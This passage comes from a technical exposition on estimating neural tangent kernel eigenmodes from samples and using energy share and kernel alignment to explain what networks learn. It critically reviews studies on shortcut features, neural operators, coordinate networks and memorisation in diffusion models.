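Draw N inputs from ρ and run backpropagation once for each to get its gradient ∇f(xₙ,θ). The inner products of these gradients make up the Gram matrix G. Each unit-length eigenvector v of G/N, with eigenvalue λ̂, is an estimate of one mode. The mode's value at xₙ is √N vₙ, where the factor √N makes its average square 1. Its value at a new input comes from the eigenvalue equation, with a sample average in place of the integral:

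φ̂(x) = (1/(λ̂√N)) Σₙ K(x,xₙ)vₙ

The division by λ̂ magnifies errors, so the extension is least reliable for slow modes.

The gradients take up far more memory than their Gram matrix G. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters, so the gradients for 500 images fill 22 gigabytes in single precision. G has only 250,000 entries and fits in one megabyte. We can compute the gradients in blocks and discard them, but forming G still takes about N²P/2 multiplications, and a full eigendecomposition takes on the order of N³ operations. Going from 500 images to 50,000 multiplies the first count by 10,000 and the second by a million.

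Matrix-free methods need only the product of G with a vector z, so they never form G itself. Computing Gz takes two steps. The first computes the gradient of Σzₙf(xₙ,θ) with respect to the parameters, and the second computes the derivative of the N outputs along that gradient, which is Gz. Automatic differentiation does each step in about the time of an ordinary pass through the sample.

The Lanczos method approximates eigenvalues from repeated products of this kind. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, start the method from the network's current error, so the same run also estimates how much of the error's energy lies near each eigenvalue. With 512 inputs and 128 outputs per input, their matrix has 65,536 rows and would fill 34 gigabytes in double precision. They use at most 2,000 products, and each approximate eigenvalue represents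 a group of true ones. For diffusion models, Urfin and colleagues use a randomised method that finds the leading eigenvectors without storing the full matrix.

Kamkari and colleagues instead represent the eigenfunctions with a neural network, partly to avoid the error from replacing a continuous operator with a matrix.

### What a sample can get wrong

G/N has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the average of the P × P matrices ∇f(xₙ,θ)∇f(xₙ,θ)ᵀ, whose expected value is J*J. For independent inputs, the expected squared distance between this average and J*J is at most E[K(x,x)²]/N, and no eigenvalue can be off by more than the distance. The typical error in any eigenvalue is therefore at most

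√(E[K(x,x)²]/N)

For the two-layer ReLU network without biases on the circle, K(x,x) is ½, so with 500 inputs the bound is about 0.022. The eigenvalue for cos φ is 0.125, well above the bound, but the one for cos 4φ is only 0.0077. The bound is pessimistic for small eigenvalues, but it shows why a sample large enough to measure the fast modes may be too small to measure the slow ones accurately. A sample also can't establish that an eigenvalue is exactly zero. In the same network, cos 3φ is a null direction, yet 51 evenly spaced inputs gave it a small positive eigenvalue.

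Eigenvectors can be much less stable than eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small error in the matrix can mix their eigenvectors completely. On the circle, cos φ and sin φ have the same eigenvalue, so a computer may return any rotated pair of them. In such cases, only the space those eigenvectors span is meaningful.

A ten-class classifier has a 10N × 10N Gram matrix, with a hundred times as many entries as the matrix for one output. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel entries between different outputs vanish in the infinite-width limit, so one output's gradients are enough there. In a finite network, using only one output can hide a null direction. Suppose both outputs of a network equal θx, with E[x²] = 1. Either output alone gives x an eigenvalue of 1. The full kernel has an eigenvalue of 2 for errors that are the same in both outputs and 0 for errors that are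 opposite, so the network can't learn x in one output and −x in the other.

### Energy share and alignment

Once we have the eigenvectors, we can ask how much of the target lies along the fast ones. Let y be the vector of target values at the N inputs. The usual summary is the share of its energy in the top m modes:

share(m) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ ⟨vᵢ,y⟩² / ‖y‖²

*Learnable Spectral Activations* (Shor, Litany and Bronstein, 2026) uses this measure after subtracting the mean from y. The share reaches 100% at m = N for every target, because the N eigenvectors form a complete basis. A randomly directed vector has a share of m/N on average, so 10% of the energy in the top 50 of 500 modes is no better than chance.

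Kernel alignment replaces the cutoff at m with a weight for each mode:

A = yᵀGy / (‖y‖²‖G‖)

where ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G. It lies between 0 and 1, and reaches 1 only if G has a single nonzero eigenvalue and y is its eigenvector. Consider 100 images in ten equal classes, and a kernel equal to 1 within each class and 0 between classes. The indicator of one class lies entirely in the top ten modes, so its share there is 100%. Its alignment is only 0.32, because ten modes have the same eigenvalue. We should therefore compare alignments between labels for the same kernel, and be careful with comparisons between kernels.

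Neither the share nor the alignment shows how long learning takes, because multiplying every kernel value by 100 makes gradient flow run 100 times as fast but leaves both unchanged.

A low share also doesn't mean that the rest of the target is unlearnable. For the network without biases on the circle, the top seven modes hold three quarters of the energy of

cos φ + cos 2φ + cos 3φ + cos 4φ

The missing quarter is cos 3φ, which training never reduces. Replacing it with cos 40φ leaves the share in the top seven modes at three quarters, but cos 40φ has a positive eigenvalue, and gradient flow reduces it to 5% of its starting size by about t = 47,000. A low share is therefore only a sign of slow learning under the present kernel, and learning may speed up if the kernel changes.

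We can use the kernel measured at initialisation to predict what training will do. By the end of training, the kernel has adapted to the labels, so a good match with them may only reflect what the network has already learned.

### Trained kernels that group images

Guo and colleagues compared kernels before and after training for two small convolutional networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They took ten images from each of ten classes and divided each kernel value by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. At initialisation, images from different classes had mixed similarities. After training, the matrix of cosines had clear blocks, with high values within classes and values near zero between them. This is close to the idealised ten-class kernel above, whose top ten modes contain all the class labels. But dividing by the lengths removes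 information about learning speed, and they don't explain how they reduced ten outputs to one kernel value.

They also found that a linear classifier could separate two classes well using the trained network's gradients. This adds little, because the network had already learned the classes and its output is a linear function of its derivatives with respect to the output weights.

The kernel was less orderly for unfamiliar images. After training on handwritten digits, the letters M, N, U, V and A had uniformly low similarity to all the digits. Printed digits are a better test than letters because they have correct answers. The network recognised the more similar printed digits better, but Guo and colleagues measured both similarity and accuracy on the trained network and did not set a threshold in advance. They also state in the introduction that kernel alignment with the labels tracks training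 progress across architectures, and in the conclusion that it correlates with final accuracy, but they don't report the measurement.

A kernel can group images by the wrong attribute too. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land, so a network can do well in training by using the background. Such a feature is called a shortcut. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcuts lie along the top modes.

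Their theory covers linear networks with data in Gaussian clusters. Suppose two clusters have orthogonal means of length 1 and an internal variance of 0.1 in every direction, and one holds 95% of the data and the other 5%. The mode along the larger cluster's mean has an eigenvalue of 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05, and the mode along the other mean has 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, so training learns the first seven times as fast. The imbalance remains after training. With labels of 1 and −1, the best linear fit has weights of size 0.90 and 0.33 along the two means. If the clusters had no internal variance, both weights would have size 1.

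Lim and colleagues tested the idea by measuring alignment on 500 sampled training images during training. The clearest evidence comes from coloured MNIST digits, where they specified colour as the shortcut label before training. In a two-layer ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, the colour's alignment after 1,000 steps was 0.098 ± 0.013 higher than the true label's over five runs. The network then reached about 92% accuracy on test digits with balanced colours, compared with over 98% when trained on ordinary MNIST.

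The evidence from photographs is weaker. For Waterbirds and for CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels after examining the trained ResNet-18's predictions on test images, so they already knew the outcome that the comparison explains. The shortcut labels also agree with the true ones on about 99% of the training images, so in a sample of 500 they differ on only about five. The measured difference for Waterbirds under cross-entropy, 0.015 ± 0.045, is therefore unsurprising.

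Two other experiments show more about when alignment predicts what a network learns. On pictures of dogs and cats whose colour predicted the animal, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour, and the colour-based label had the higher alignment. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied more on the animal, and its kernel was more aligned with the true label throughout training. But alignment gave the wrong prediction when the birds in Waterbirds were made 40% smaller. The final predictions were closer to the background than to the true label, although the background had the lower alignment. Most training images showed landbirds, so the network had first learned to answer "landbird" every time, and the true label was closer to that constant answer than the background label was.

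### Slow modes that mix frequencies

On a circle with uniform data, each mode of a wide network has a single frequency. Ainslie and colleagues tested whether this is also true of neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another. They trained five models to solve the one-dimensional Poisson equation, taking the force at 128 grid points as input and returning the solution. Training used Adam for 12,000 steps, and they measured the kernel, including Adam's preconditioner, over the last 100. Because they measured the kernel at the end of training, it explains where the remaining error is but does not predict that error from the start.

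One model was a dense network with a smooth activation. When the training forces contained every frequency equally, 60% of its remaining squared error lay in directions where the error shrank by less than 0.001% per step. At that rate, the error takes at least 69,000 steps to halve. It shrank this slowly partly because the schedule had by then lowered the learning rate to about 1% of its starting value.

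These slow directions appeared only in the kernel for the whole batch. Ainslie and colleagues also computed a version that ignored how a correction on one input affects the others, and in that version none of the error lay in such slow directions. Examining one training input at a time would therefore have missed the problem.

The participation ratio of each mode, calculated after averaging the kernel over the batch, shows whether the slow modes were single frequencies. The ratio is 1/Σpₖ², where pₖ is the mode's squared inner product with the k-th sine wave and the pₖ add up to 1. It is 1 for a single sine wave and about 43 for a random direction in 128 dimensions. The two dense networks had modes with ratios near 43. The modes of a linear Fourier neural operator, which has separate weights for each frequency, were single sine waves when the forces were smooth.

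A slow mode that mixes many frequencies leaves about the same error at each of them. The true solution of the Poisson equation has little energy at high frequencies, so the same absolute error is a larger fraction of the solution there. On a plot of relative error, this looks like spectral bias, even though the network isn't learning the high frequencies more slowly. In the dense networks, the errors at all the affected frequencies reached their final level at almost the same step.

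The participation ratios alone would be less convincing because they depend on the individual eigenvectors. The averaged kernel of the dense network with the smooth activation was close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so its eigenvalues were nearly equal and its individual eigenvectors were poorly determined. The flat error and the simultaneous finish don't depend on identifying the eigenvectors.

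One of the five models also gives a rare measurement of a real null space. It had one adjustable weight for each of the 32 lowest-frequency sine waves and none for the other 96. It learned the 32 almost exactly, and all its remaining error was in the kernel's null space.

### Predictions from the kernel

Shor and colleagues studied coordinate networks, which store one signal by mapping a position or time to the colour or sound there. They replaced the fixed activation function with

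u + Σₖ aₖ sin(2πku)

and trained the coefficients aₖ along with the weights. Their curves show a larger share of the target's energy in the top modes than for SIREN and FINER, two established designs with fixed sine-based activations. They don't state when in training they measured these kernels, so we can't treat the shares as predictions.

A larger share in the fast modes also doesn't always mean faster early training. The new network was ahead of FINER on only 5 of 24 photographs after 500 steps, but on 21 after 5,000. If the share were all that mattered, we would expect the advantage to appear sooner. But the kernel changes during training, and the networks were trained with Adam, so this is only weak evidence against the measure.

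A separate experiment did start from the kernel at initialisation. Training the coefficients adds a term to the kernel, and Shor and colleagues used this term to predict how much further the loss should fall in one step than with frozen coefficients. They tested the prediction on six photographs with three random starts each. The measured extra fall averaged 81% of the prediction when the step size was 0.01 divided by the largest eigenvalue, and 98% when the step was a tenth of that size. The prediction has to become exact as the step shrinks, so the useful result is how quickly it becomes inaccurate as steps grow.

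They also used the starting kernel to compare different sets of added sine functions, scaled so that the added eigenvalues had the same sum. For a target with sharp edges, the added functions contributed 0.061 to the squared gradient, ⟨Δ,TΔ⟩, when their frequencies were whole numbers. They contributed at most 0.005 when the frequencies were random, but 0.062 on average when the whole-number frequencies were shifted slightly. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on the frequencies being exact whole numbers.

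Urfin and colleagues went furthest in testing a prediction about a whole training run. Their theory predicts two groups of eigenvalues, one for general features and one for memorisation. They looked for these groups in 32 × 32-pixel greyscale photographs of faces, first using the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Both groups appeared, but the one for general features contained about n eigenvalues, where n is the number of photographs, instead of the predicted d = 1,024, the number of pixels. They suggest that this is because real images vary unevenly, which the theory's data model doesn't capture well.

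This kernel made it possible to keep the top r modes and discard the rest. For large enough n, the test error was lowest near r = n. As r increased further, the generated faces looked more like the training photographs, and with every mode included they reproduced those photographs. The onset of memorisation depended on r/n, as we would expect if the second group of modes causes it.

They then trained a finite network on 256 photographs, with eight noisy versions of each. At initialisation, its kernel already had a gap after about 256 eigenvalues, and the gap persisted while the share of generated images that were copies of training photographs rose from 0 to 86%. In another run, they added a penalty that damped the modes below the gap. Over 10,000 steps, none of the generated images were copies, compared with about 50% without the penalty, and the test loss was no worse. However, the penalty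 followed the 256th eigenvalue as it changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty could have been set from the initial kernel alone.
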